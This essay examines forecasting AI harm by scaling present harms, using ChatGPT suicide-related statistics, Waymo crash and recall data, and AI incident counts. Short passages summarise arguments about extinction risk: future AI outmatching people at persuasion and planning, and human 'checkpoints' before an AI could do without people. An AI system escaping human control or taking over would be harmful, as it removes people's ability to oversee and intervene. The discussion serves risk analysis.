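# Predicting the harms of more powerful AI by multiplying the harms of narrow AI

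## How present harms are scaled up, and what the calculation assumes

Forecasts of harm from artificial intelligence (AI) often start from the harm it already does. A researcher or journalist takes a count of present damage, such as crashes or wrongful decisions, and multiplies it by the growth they expect in the technology's use or power. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made a forecast of this general kind in 2016, predicting that AI failures would become more frequent and more serious. Stuart Russell, also a computer scientist, argues from the effects of social media algorithms to those of more capable systems. The method takes little effort and starts from evidence. It works well for some kinds of harm, but for others it can greatly overestimate or underestimate the damage.

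Much of the evidence comes from narrow AI, meaning a system built for one kind of task, such as ranking posts or driving a car. For such a system the calculation has three factors:

harm = harm rate × exposure × severity

The multiplication model estimates expected harm by multiplying the harm rate, exposure and severity. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of use, such as crashes per million miles. Exposure is the amount of use, measured in miles, users, decisions or messages. Severity is the loss that one harmful event causes. Suppose a program that reads invoices makes one serious mistake in every 10,000, a company runs two million invoices through it each year, and each mistake costs $500 to fix. The company should expect 200 mistakes and a loss of $100,000 a year. If it runs four million invoices, it should expect to lose $200,000. Some forecasters add a factor for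 capability.

### More use, or a stronger system

Going from two million invoices to four million is scaling by deployment, in which the same system does more of the same work. Exposure has a natural unit, the invoice, so the meaning of "twice as much exposure" is clear.

Scaling by capability means replacing the system with a stronger one, and nobody has a unit for measuring how much stronger it is. Suppose a new model answers 80% of the questions on a test correctly, where the old one answered 40%. Its correct answers have doubled, while its errors have fallen from 60% to 20%, a third of what they were. A forecaster could use the same result to defend multiplying today's harm by two or by one third. Greater capability also changes all the factors at once. A better system may make fewer mistakes per task, which lowers the rate, but people then trust it with more tasks and more important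 ones, which raises exposure and severity. It may also do things the old system could not, and there is no past rate to multiply for those.

Even deployment can be hard to measure consistently, because the amount of exposure per user changes over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) describes people using ChatGPT more often and for a broader range of tasks, while the user base becomes more global and more diverse, so a "user" in 2026 represents a different amount of exposure from a "user" in 2024. Exposure also varies from person to person. Teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to company figures in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, but a small group, under 2%, talk to it for more than three hours at a stretch.

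### The ChatGPT estimate

The best-known public example of the multiplication also involves ChatGPT. ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, so it is not narrow AI in the sense above, although Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) classes current chatbots as narrow and reserves "general" for systems that match or surpass human intelligence. An analyst can still treat one use of ChatGPT, such as conversations about suicide, as a single task with a single rate.

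OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post from October of that year, put the share of weekly users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent at around 0.15%. The post gave no total number of users. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said earlier that month that ChatGPT had more than 800 million a week, and Sky News' *Over 1.2m people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide* put the two numbers together:

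0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

The figure has since grown. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) raised the user count to more than 900 million in February 2026 but gave no new rate. In August, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) multiplied the old rate by the new count to get 1.35 million. The increase of 150,000 comes entirely from the larger user count.

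*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) applies the 0.15% rate more widely, to American users of all the main chatbots, assuming they behave as ChatGPT's users do. The paper acknowledges this weakness. OpenAI's share of chatbot users fell from around 80% to around 60% over 2024 and 2025, so a growing part of the total depends on this assumption rather than on OpenAI's measurement.

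It is easy to make mistakes when the unit changes. *AI in Psychotherapy*, a review, applies OpenAI's estimate that 0.05% of messages show explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking to 2.4 billion messages a week, and reports 12 million such messages, but the product is 1.2 million. The 2.4 billion figure also looks doubtful, since it would mean that 900 million weekly users send fewer than three messages each.

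Reporters made a subtler mistake in the first days of coverage, when they multiplied the failure rate from one population of conversations by the size of another. OpenAI had tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and scored 91% of the answers as compliant with the behaviour it wanted. Sky News inferred that tens of thousands of people might be receiving content that could worsen their mental health, and Moore drew the same conclusion for the radio station LBC in *Over one million people speak to ChatGPT about suicide every week*. Their arithmetic was if anything cautious, since 9% of 1.2 million is 108,000. But OpenAI had chosen the test conversations because they were likely to draw out bad answers, and it warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

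The 0.15% figure is uncertain. OpenAI notes that small differences in measurement can change it considerably because such conversations are so rare. A detector must also tolerate some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. If it flags 1,500 of a million users, and wrongly flags only 0.05% of those who have no such plans, about 500 of the 1,500 are mistakes. Cases that the detector misses make the estimate too low, and the post does not give the size of either error.

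### Distress among users, and harm from the product

Even a better rate would not fix the main problem, which is that the 1.2 million is an estimate of how many people in distress use ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* confused the two when it presented the finding as a statement on "the scale of how AI can exacerbate mental health issues". People contemplated suicide long before chatbots existed, and any product with 800 million users will have many users who do.

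To get from distress to harm one needs a comparison group, that is, people who resemble the users in age, country, health and earlier distress but who do not use the chatbot. The quantity of interest is then

attributable harm = (rate among users − rate among comparable non-users) × number of users

If 0.10% of comparable non-users were planning suicide in a given week, the users' rate of 0.15% would be 0.05 percentage points higher, which is 400,000 extra people among 800 million users. If the non-users' rate were also 0.15%, the difference would be zero. If it were 0.20%, the difference would be minus 400,000, and the chatbot would seem to be protecting people. These non-user rates are invented, and OpenAI published no real one. Getting one is hard, partly because non-users leave no chat logs to search, so researchers would have to question both groups in the same way. Finding comparable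 non-users is also hard because distressed people may seek out chatbots, which would raise the rate among users even if the product had no effect.

Statistical adjustment can partly separate the harm a chatbot does from the distress its users already had. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed a group in which 51.5% had had some form of suicidal ideation in the past year, and asked about experiences such as a chatbot encouraging a harmful behaviour or discouraging them from talking with other people. It then examined how these experiences were associated with outcomes, adjusting for current distress, active suicidal thoughts, self-injury, inpatient care and frequency of use. Adjustment cannot account for differences that nobody measured, and an association does not show which factor caused the other. A trial that randomly assigned people to different versions of a chatbot would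 handle both problems better.

The rest of the evidence is mixed. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure is much closer to a harm rate than OpenAI's number, but it is self-reported. Another review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, cites a study in which 3% of users of the companion app Replika reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The same review cites a test of 29 commercial chatbot agents, none of which responded adequately to a crisis.

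Case reports describe harm, which OpenAI's figure doesn't measure, but they lack the denominator that OpenAI has. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) gathers 185 first-hand and second-hand reports. The illness was thought to be new in 44.9% of them, and four mention a death by suicide. Nobody knows how many users the 185 reports stand for.

Single cases show why the comparison matters and why it is hard to make. NPR reported on Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in 2025 at 29 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. The chatbot had urged her to seek professional help and had given her a crisis line number. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot, more of her daughter's distress would have reached her family, her best friend or her therapist, and that she might be alive. Counting conversations cannot test this belief, because it is about what would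 have happened otherwise.

### Opposite conclusions from the same method

The 0.15% figure can seem alarming or reassuring. OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare", while Moore called the resulting 1.2 million "staggering". Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology, said in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* that a small percentage of hundreds of millions can be quite a few people.

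People disagree about more powerful AI in the same way. Pessimists see present harms as early signs of larger ones. Optimists argue that hundreds of millions of people already use these systems and the damage is modest, so stronger systems should do modest damage too. Both sides predict future harms by multiplying present ones, but they disagree about whether present harms are large.

Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, give the pessimistic prediction a firmer basis than multiplying present harms. They had helped to gather signatures for a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and they were answering the complaint that it distracted from present harms. They reply that present harms and the risk of extinction have the same causes. Engineers do not know how to make AI systems reliably behave as intended. For example, one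 AI system meant to allocate health care by need used past spending to measure need, and so discriminated against Black patients, on whom less money had been spent. Competition and weak accountability then push organisations to deploy systems before checking them properly. If nobody deals with these causes, Brauner and Chan argue, more powerful and more widely used systems will do more harm.

This argument gives good reason to expect more powerful AI to do more harm, but little evidence of how much more, because two harms can share a cause and still differ enormously in frequency and severity. Brauner and Chan get from biased allocation to human extinction by adding the premise that future systems may outmatch people at persuasion, planning and inventing technology. That premise does not come from the record of present harms.

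Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue for putting present harms first in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema. They write that surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions are well documented, and that because governments and researchers have limited attention, making extinction a global priority would take effort away from these known problems. They also expect warning, because someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories before an AI system could do without people, and each step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger growing and intervene.

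The two essays disagree less about AI today than about how much warning the world will get. It is reasonable to deal with present harms now and return to the larger risk when a checkpoint approaches if danger has to pass through slow, visible stages, but this is a poor plan if danger can grow without anything visibly going wrong. Brookings also favors dealing with present harms first, but it rejects the extrapolation to general systems, arguing that the failures of narrow systems stay limited in scope because the systems are narrow, which is no reason to expect the same of general ones.

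### Six assumptions

Anyone who multiplies today's harm to get tomorrow's is relying on six assumptions, usually without stating them.

The calculation assumes that the harm rate is stable. In the ChatGPT case, both the share of users in distress and the share of bad answers can change. OpenAI estimated that its updates had cut the rate of unsatisfactory answers on self-harm by 65%, and it warned that future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at the company, objected in Futurism's *Move Fast and Break Teens* that the figures came without a comparison to earlier months. A single measurement cannot show whether a rate is rising or falling. Georgetown Law (2025) added that OpenAI had not described its method in detail or promised regular updates. The choice of unit can also hide a trend. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes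 users who drift towards delusion or crisis over days or weeks, sometimes with no single message that looks unsafe, and a rate per message would miss them.

The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If a million users each face a separate one-in-a-thousand risk of harm in a year, about 1,000 will be harmed, and the count will nearly always fall between 900 and 1,100. Now suppose they all depend on one model, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a flaw that harms every user. The long-run average is still 1,000 a year, but in 999 years out of 1,000 nobody is harmed, and in the remaining year a million people are. This is correlated failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause. Multiplication gets the average right only if the forecaster knows the true risk, and when failures are correlated, a short record will usually contain no harm, which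 makes the risk look like zero.

The calculation assumes that the average harm per failure stays constant as AI becomes more powerful. Past losses can give a poor estimate of that average when the losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events make up much of the total. If 99 accidents cost $1 each and the hundredth costs $10,000, the average loss is about $101, but a forecaster who counts only the first 99 will estimate $1. A stronger system may also do more damage each time it fails, because people have given it more to control.

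The calculation assumes that different harms can be added together. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning, 0.15% of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% of psychosis or mania. These add up to 0.37%, or 2.96 million of 800 million users. But the company points out that the categories overlap, so the number of distinct people could be anywhere from 1.2 million to 2.96 million. Adding can also underestimate harm, because a person who is both delusional and cut off from friends may be in far more danger than the two problems would suggest separately.

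The calculation assumes that the harm already occurs at a measurable rate. A count of zero stays zero when multiplied, whether the harm is impossible, beyond the system's current abilities, or just rare. If 1,000 independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the usual 95% confidence limit), which would mean three million failures over a billion uses.

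The calculation assumes that society's capacity to respond stays constant. This assumption needs a separate model, because the record of present harms can show no sign of a problem even when the assumption fails.

### Capacity that hides a growing load

Most systems that can do harm have people who catch some of it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, available since May 2026, that lets an adult user nominate a friend or relative for the company to alert if the user seems to be at serious risk of self-harm. Software flags the conversation, and a small team of trained people reviews it before any alert goes out, ideally within an hour. That team, like families, doctors and crisis lines, is part of a resilience buffer, the spare capacity in people and institutions that absorbs, corrects or repairs harm before it spreads.

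In the simplest model of a buffer, everything up to the limit of capacity is dealt with and everything beyond it gets through:

harm that gets through = load − capacity, or zero if capacity is larger

Suppose a team can review 100 cases an hour. When 80 arrive, it reviews them all and no harm is visible. If the load doubles to 160, 60 cases go unreviewed each hour. A forecaster who expected the load to double, and so multiplied the current harm by two, would predict zero harm.

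| Load today | Harm today | Forecast by doubling today's harm | Harm when load doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 120 | 20 | 40 | 140 |
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,800 | 1,900 |

Capacity is 100 in every row. Once the load exceeds capacity, doubling the present harm always gives a forecast that is 100 too low. If the load grows by a factor of *k*, the multiplication model gives *k* × (load − capacity), the buffer model gives *k* × load − capacity, and the gap is (*k* − 1) × capacity. When the load is ten times capacity, multiplication is a fair guide because the gap hardly matters. It is least accurate when the load is near capacity, where present harm is small or absent and people have the least reason to worry.

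Capacity can change as well. If the company hires reviewers and capacity rises to 200, a load of 160 does no harm, and a forecaster who expected harm to rise with use will have overestimated it. If a third of the team leaves while the load stays at 80, about 13 cases an hour get through, although the AI system has not changed. Capacity in practice can also differ from capacity on paper. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, tested the teenage version of ChatGPT and found that it often alerted parents late or never, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI disputes that the tests reflect how the safeguards work.

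People can foresee a full buffer if they track the load as well as the harm. In the standard mathematical model of a single queue, where cases arrive at random and take varying times to handle, the average time from arrival to completion is 1 ÷ (capacity − load). With capacity for 100 cases an hour, a case takes three minutes on average when 80 arrive each hour, 12 minutes when 95 arrive and an hour when 99 arrive. Every case is still reviewed, so a count of harm would stay at zero even as the average time grew twentyfold.

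## Driverless cars: a measured rate per mile and failures that strike a whole fleet

Driverless taxis provide the best data for the multiplication model. Operators know how far their cars have driven, federal rules require them to report crashes, and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities. The leading American operator is Waymo, a sister company of Google. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver, according to Waymo's published safety data.

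### Crashes per million miles

Over those 271.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with a reported injury, regardless of fault, or about 0.67 per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,024 such crashes over the same distance.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
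| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers depends on the kind of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had 404, and seven crashes that hurt pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93. The difference was smallest for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 injury crashes instead of 169. These collisions make up almost half of the Waymo cars' injury crashes.

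The human crash rate is harder to estimate than Waymo's. Waymo starts with police records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate because drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's injury rate would still be about three quarters lower than the human rate.

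American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Over 3.2 trillion miles, that is 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate should be compared with the second figure, because Waymo counts its own vehicles. Using the first would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

The choice of city also changes the result. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but it is 90% below the human rate in San Francisco and 65% below it in Los Angeles, mainly because the human rate is much higher in San Francisco.

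Outside researchers also find fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles. Its summary, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to require a police report, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The advantage was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', though the sample there was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) noted that the San Francisco result may reflect inconsistent decisions about which crashes count as reportable. It also reported that Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers, so in many of the front-to-rear collisions above, the other driver probably hit the Waymo.

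The full study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), covers a company with unusually good records. IIHS argues that fragmented US data on driverless cars makes crash rates hard to compare accurately, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types, which cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than people do.

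Streetsblog USA objects that the average human driver is far too low a bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and people in old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, which found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general over 25.3 million miles, and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles. So Waymo's newer cars explain very little of the gap.

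Nobody has a comparable rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Waymo compares its software with a model of such a driver in individual crashes. In January 2026, one of its taxis braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting a child in Santa Monica, and the company said that an attentive human would have hit the child harder, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). That claim comes from a simulation, which is much weaker evidence than a count of crashes.

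Multiplying a crash rate by mileage works only if the rate holds as mileage grows, and so far it has. Waymo's update at 170 million miles reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and the figure was the same at 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and at 271 million. Each total includes the earlier miles, so some agreement is automatic, but about 100 million miles have been added since the first of these updates, and a large change in the rate over those miles would have shown. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars, while its crash rate per million miles fell. Multiplying the old rate by the new mileage would therefore have slightly overestimated the number of accidents.

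### How many miles a claim needs

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a fleet can drive a long way without one by luck. Suppose its cars cause *r* deaths per mile on average, and each death is independent of the others. The probability of no deaths in *n* miles is then e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper limit is the value of *r* at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3, and *r* ≈ 3/*n*

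The 0.3% limit for 1,000 trials without a failure is 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. For driverless cars, *n* is the number of miles driven without a death, and 3/*n* has to fall below the human death rate. American roads had 39,345 deaths over about 3.3 trillion miles in 2024, or 1.2 per 100 million miles, so the cars would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death. In 2013 the rate was nearer 1.07, based on figures in Fortune (2016), which would have required about 280 million miles.

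A single death raises the upper limit on the expected number of deaths from 3 to about 4.7, which raises the required distance to roughly 395 million miles. Showing a small improvement takes far more miles. If a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, then over 4.5 billion miles it should have about 43 deaths where human drivers would have 54. Chance alone could account for a gap of 11, so even that distance gives only about an even chance of showing that the fleet's death rate is lower.

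Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded in *Driving to safety*, a study for the research institute RAND, that it would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how reliable driverless cars are in terms of deaths and injuries. Test fleets of the time would have needed tens or hundreds of years to drive that far. No developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and Paddock told reporters that even 10 million would not be enough.

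Waymo now drives over four million miles a week. Kalra and Paddock argued that nobody could drive enough miles to demonstrate the cars' safety before putting them on sale or into service. Waymo's mileage is consistent with that argument because Waymo collected most of it while carrying passengers, which made the public part of the test.

Even 271 million miles are not enough to draw a firm conclusion about deaths. The 250 million figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and it uses a national rate that includes freeways and country roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all. The company says it still has too few miles to judge deaths separately, and it reports them together with serious injuries.

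The evidence for that combined group is strong. Given the human rate of 0.21 events per million miles, about 14 million miles without an event would have been enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower. Waymo's figures imply three events in 271.3 million miles. The exact Poisson method, which the company uses for its confidence intervals, gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8 expected events over that distance. Waymo's rate is therefore at most 0.032 per million miles, less than a sixth of the human rate.

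All these calculations treat each mile as a separate trial. That assumption is roughly true when the danger comes from a pedestrian stepping into the road or another driver running a red light, but false when it comes from something all the cars share.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights at major intersections. Waymo had about 1,000 taxis in the city, and cars stopped in the middle of rides. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

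Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the cars went through more than 7,000 of them that day. But it sometimes also requests human confirmation that the way is clear. The power cut produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Waymo had set up these checks when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that mobile phone networks also failed, which Waymo's account does not mention.

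A help desk for driverless cars can be large enough on every ordinary day and still fail when many cars need help at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of 1,000 cars needs one minute of help an hour, at random times. On average about 17 need it at any moment, and 30 helpers will nearly always be enough. If a power cut makes 500 cars request help in the same minute, 470 of them have to wait, even though no car has become worse at driving. The choice of 30 helpers assumes that cars need help independently of one another, and the average load doesn't show whether they do.

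According to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving cars in a particular order. That is hard for an operator whose software and remote staff handle each car separately.

Waymo's crash rate includes any collision with a stopped Waymo, but not the time that other people lose behind one. Axios warned that hundreds of frozen taxis could block emergency crews in an earthquake, flood or fire. Someone may die because an ambulance is delayed without any crash being recorded, so a forecast that multiplies the crash rate by the miles driven will omit that death.

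### One fault in every car

The school bus recall shows a fault in the software itself. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the software had long contained a feature to keep taxis from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, it sometimes classed a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus, and the car drove past.

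The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a Waymo taxi drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta while children were getting off. NHTSA had only one incident to go on, but it used simple multiplication, reasoning that earlier cases were likely because the taxis drove about two million miles a week. It was right. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported that school officials in Austin eventually counted 24 violations.

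The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and according to the report, 100% of them had the defect. Human drivers could hardly all develop the same new fault overnight. Ice or a confusing sign can lead several of them to make mistakes, but if one driver in Austin misunderstands the law on school buses, drivers in Atlanta don't start to misunderstand it the same week.

Even so, a fault in every car need not harm many people at once. The school bus fault was in the whole fleet, but it needed a stopped bus to set it off, and taxis met those one at a time. The 12 police citations that Waymo linked to the fault came over seven weeks, and no car hit anyone. In the power cut, a single event put many cars in the same difficulty within minutes. The most dangerous combination is a shared fault with a shared trigger, for example software that misreads smoke on the day of a large fire. (Systems from different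 companies can also fail together by reacting to one another, as trading algorithms have done.)

Shared software also has a large advantage over human drivers, because one repair can quickly reach every car. Waymo decided on a repair on 30 October and had installed it in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, 18 days later. After a Waymo taxi drove into a flooded road on 20 April 2026, the whole fleet received an interim update the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

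### Are shared faults rare and quickly fixed?

One defense of multiplication is that fleet-wide faults are rare and are fixed too quickly to matter much. Waymo's recalls from December 2025 to November 2026 can be used to test this claim.

| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving past stopped school buses | 3,067 | Update complete by 17 November 2025, but incidents continued |
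| May 2026 | Driving into flooded roads | 3,791 | Interim update on 20 April |
| June 2026 | Entering closed freeway work zones | 3,871 | Freeway trips stopped, then similar incidents in November |
| November 2026 | Driving on in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No final remedy by 20 November |
| November 2026 | Moving off after an officer's signal to stop | 4,488 | Update complete on 6 November |

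Five recalls in under a year is not rare, but the count is weak evidence about next year. If such faults arrive at random, five in a year is compatible with a long-run average of anywhere from about two to 12 a year. The vehicle counts for November come from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), by the car-news site AutoSpies.

Installing an update is quick, but making one that works can take much longer. Waymo told reporters that after the November update its cars did better around school buses than human drivers, but the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of happened after the repair date. Waymo replied that it had received no citations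 since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and queried a remote human assistant about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers passed the same bus, so a comparison of rates might still favour Waymo. But a software update that corrects the car's own reasoning will not prevent wrong answers from support staff.

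Waymo had less success fixing how its cars drove on freeways. They entered closed work zones at least 13 times before the June recall, and the company stopped freeway trips while it worked on the problem. On 5 November, after Waymo had made its fixes, three of its taxis drove into a construction closure near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling its cars there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026). Waymo said the work-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

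So the reply is wrong about frequency and only partly right about speed, but the damage so far has been small. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reports that one of the five faults, involving officers' signals, led to a collision. Waymo reported no collisions from the school bus or freeway faults. The faults were mostly near misses, which did little damage but could have done much more.

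The driving record contains too few independent trials to show that the damage will stay small. If any new software release could introduce a dangerous fault, each release is one trial, however far the cars then drive. If Waymo had put out 50 releases with no disaster, the chance of a disaster could still be as high as 6% per release by the 3/*n* rule, whether the fleet had driven 271 million miles or 27 billion. Waymo's published rate is also an average over all its past software, since splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each, and the next release may be better or worse than that average.

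A larger fleet also drives more miles with a fault before it is repaired. Eight weeks passed between the first school bus incident and the end of the update. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles with the fault in that time, and at four million a week it would have driven 32 million.

### What to multiply, and what to estimate separately

The per-mile rate gives a good forecast of ordinary injury crashes on surface streets in the cities Waymo already serves. At four million miles a week, its fleet drives 208 million miles a year and should have about 139 injury crashes over that distance, compared with 784 for human drivers. Forecasts for freeways, snow and new cities need separate evidence, because the rate comes from driving that didn't include them. Estimating the rate of deaths requires data from more miles, and measuring the harm from blocked streets requires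 a count of the delays they cause.

To account for shared faults, we have to estimate how often they happen and how much harm each one does before somebody stops it. Insurers have methods for adding up linked losses like these. Suppose a bad update causes 500 injury crashes in one afternoon once every 20 years. That raises the average by 25 crashes a year, to 164, which is still about a fifth of the human figure. A city choosing between Waymo and human drivers on the average alone should choose Waymo. But on the afternoon of the bad update, ambulance crews would face more injury crashes than the fleet normally has in three years.

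## Counting AI incidents, and whether small ones predict large ones

Few AI companies publish anything like Waymo's mileage, so forecasters have often had to work from counts of failures alone. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, listed past AI failures and predicted that failures would grow in frequency and severity "proportionate to AIs' capability". (The second author, M. S. Spellchecker of Microsoft, is presumably a joke.)

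The list has 16 entries, six from 1959 to 2013 and ten from 2015 and 2016, which Yampolskiy and Spellchecker took for an exponential trend. But they picked the entries by hand and included only the first occurrence of each kind of failure. A chatbot that became abusive on Twitter in 2016 is on the list, but any later abusive chatbot would be left out. The list therefore shows how often they noticed a new kind of failure, not how often AI failed.

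Recent failures are also easier to find. Nearly all the examples in a later collection, *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019), date from 2016 to 2019. AI systems surely failed often before 2016, but fewer people recorded the failures.

The 2016 list does not show failures becoming more serious either. The 1983 entry is a warning system that falsely reported a nuclear attack, and the 2010 entry is a stock market crash. The 2016 entries include a fatal car accident, but also a champion-level Go program that lost one game.

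The prediction rests more on an argument than on the list of incidents. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker generalise that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. A system that can do more things has more ways to fail, so a general system would have all the failures of the narrow ones, plus new failures that arise when several combine. This argument is a decent guide to what will go wrong. For example, they predicted that software for screening job applicants would be biased, and three years later Scott and Yampolskiy could cite a sexist hiring system at Amazon. But the argument can't be used to predict how often failures will happen, because "eventually" could mean once a day or once a century. Predicting failures "proportionate" to capability would also require a unit of capability, which nobody has.

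They make a separate claim about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They treat failures of narrow AI as comparable to ordinary computer security failures, which people survive and repair, but argue that a single failure of a superintelligent system could be a catastrophe with no chance of recovery. The list provides no evidence for or against this claim, since people recovered from every failure on it. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the word "proportionate", because a harm that rises in proportion to capability does not suddenly become irreversible.

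### Counts since 2016

Later researchers replaced the hand-picked list with databases. The best known is the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm or nearly did. It held 92 incidents when Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed it for *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021). The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites 149 for 2023, from an earlier edition of the report. The annual count grew by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. If it kept growing at 55% a year, it would pass 3,200 in 2030.

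The curve depends on how incidents are reported and recorded as well as how often they occur, which matters when extending it. Human editors review each submission to the database, which keeps the quality high but slows the work. Stanford HAI notes that coverage leans towards English-language media and high-profile cases. The editors also revise the totals for past years. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 109 new entries between February and April 2026, some of them for older events. The next batch included a cluster of reports from Kosovo. The AI Incident Database (2026) warned readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harm occurs in a country or at a company, because some of them come from editors working through old news.

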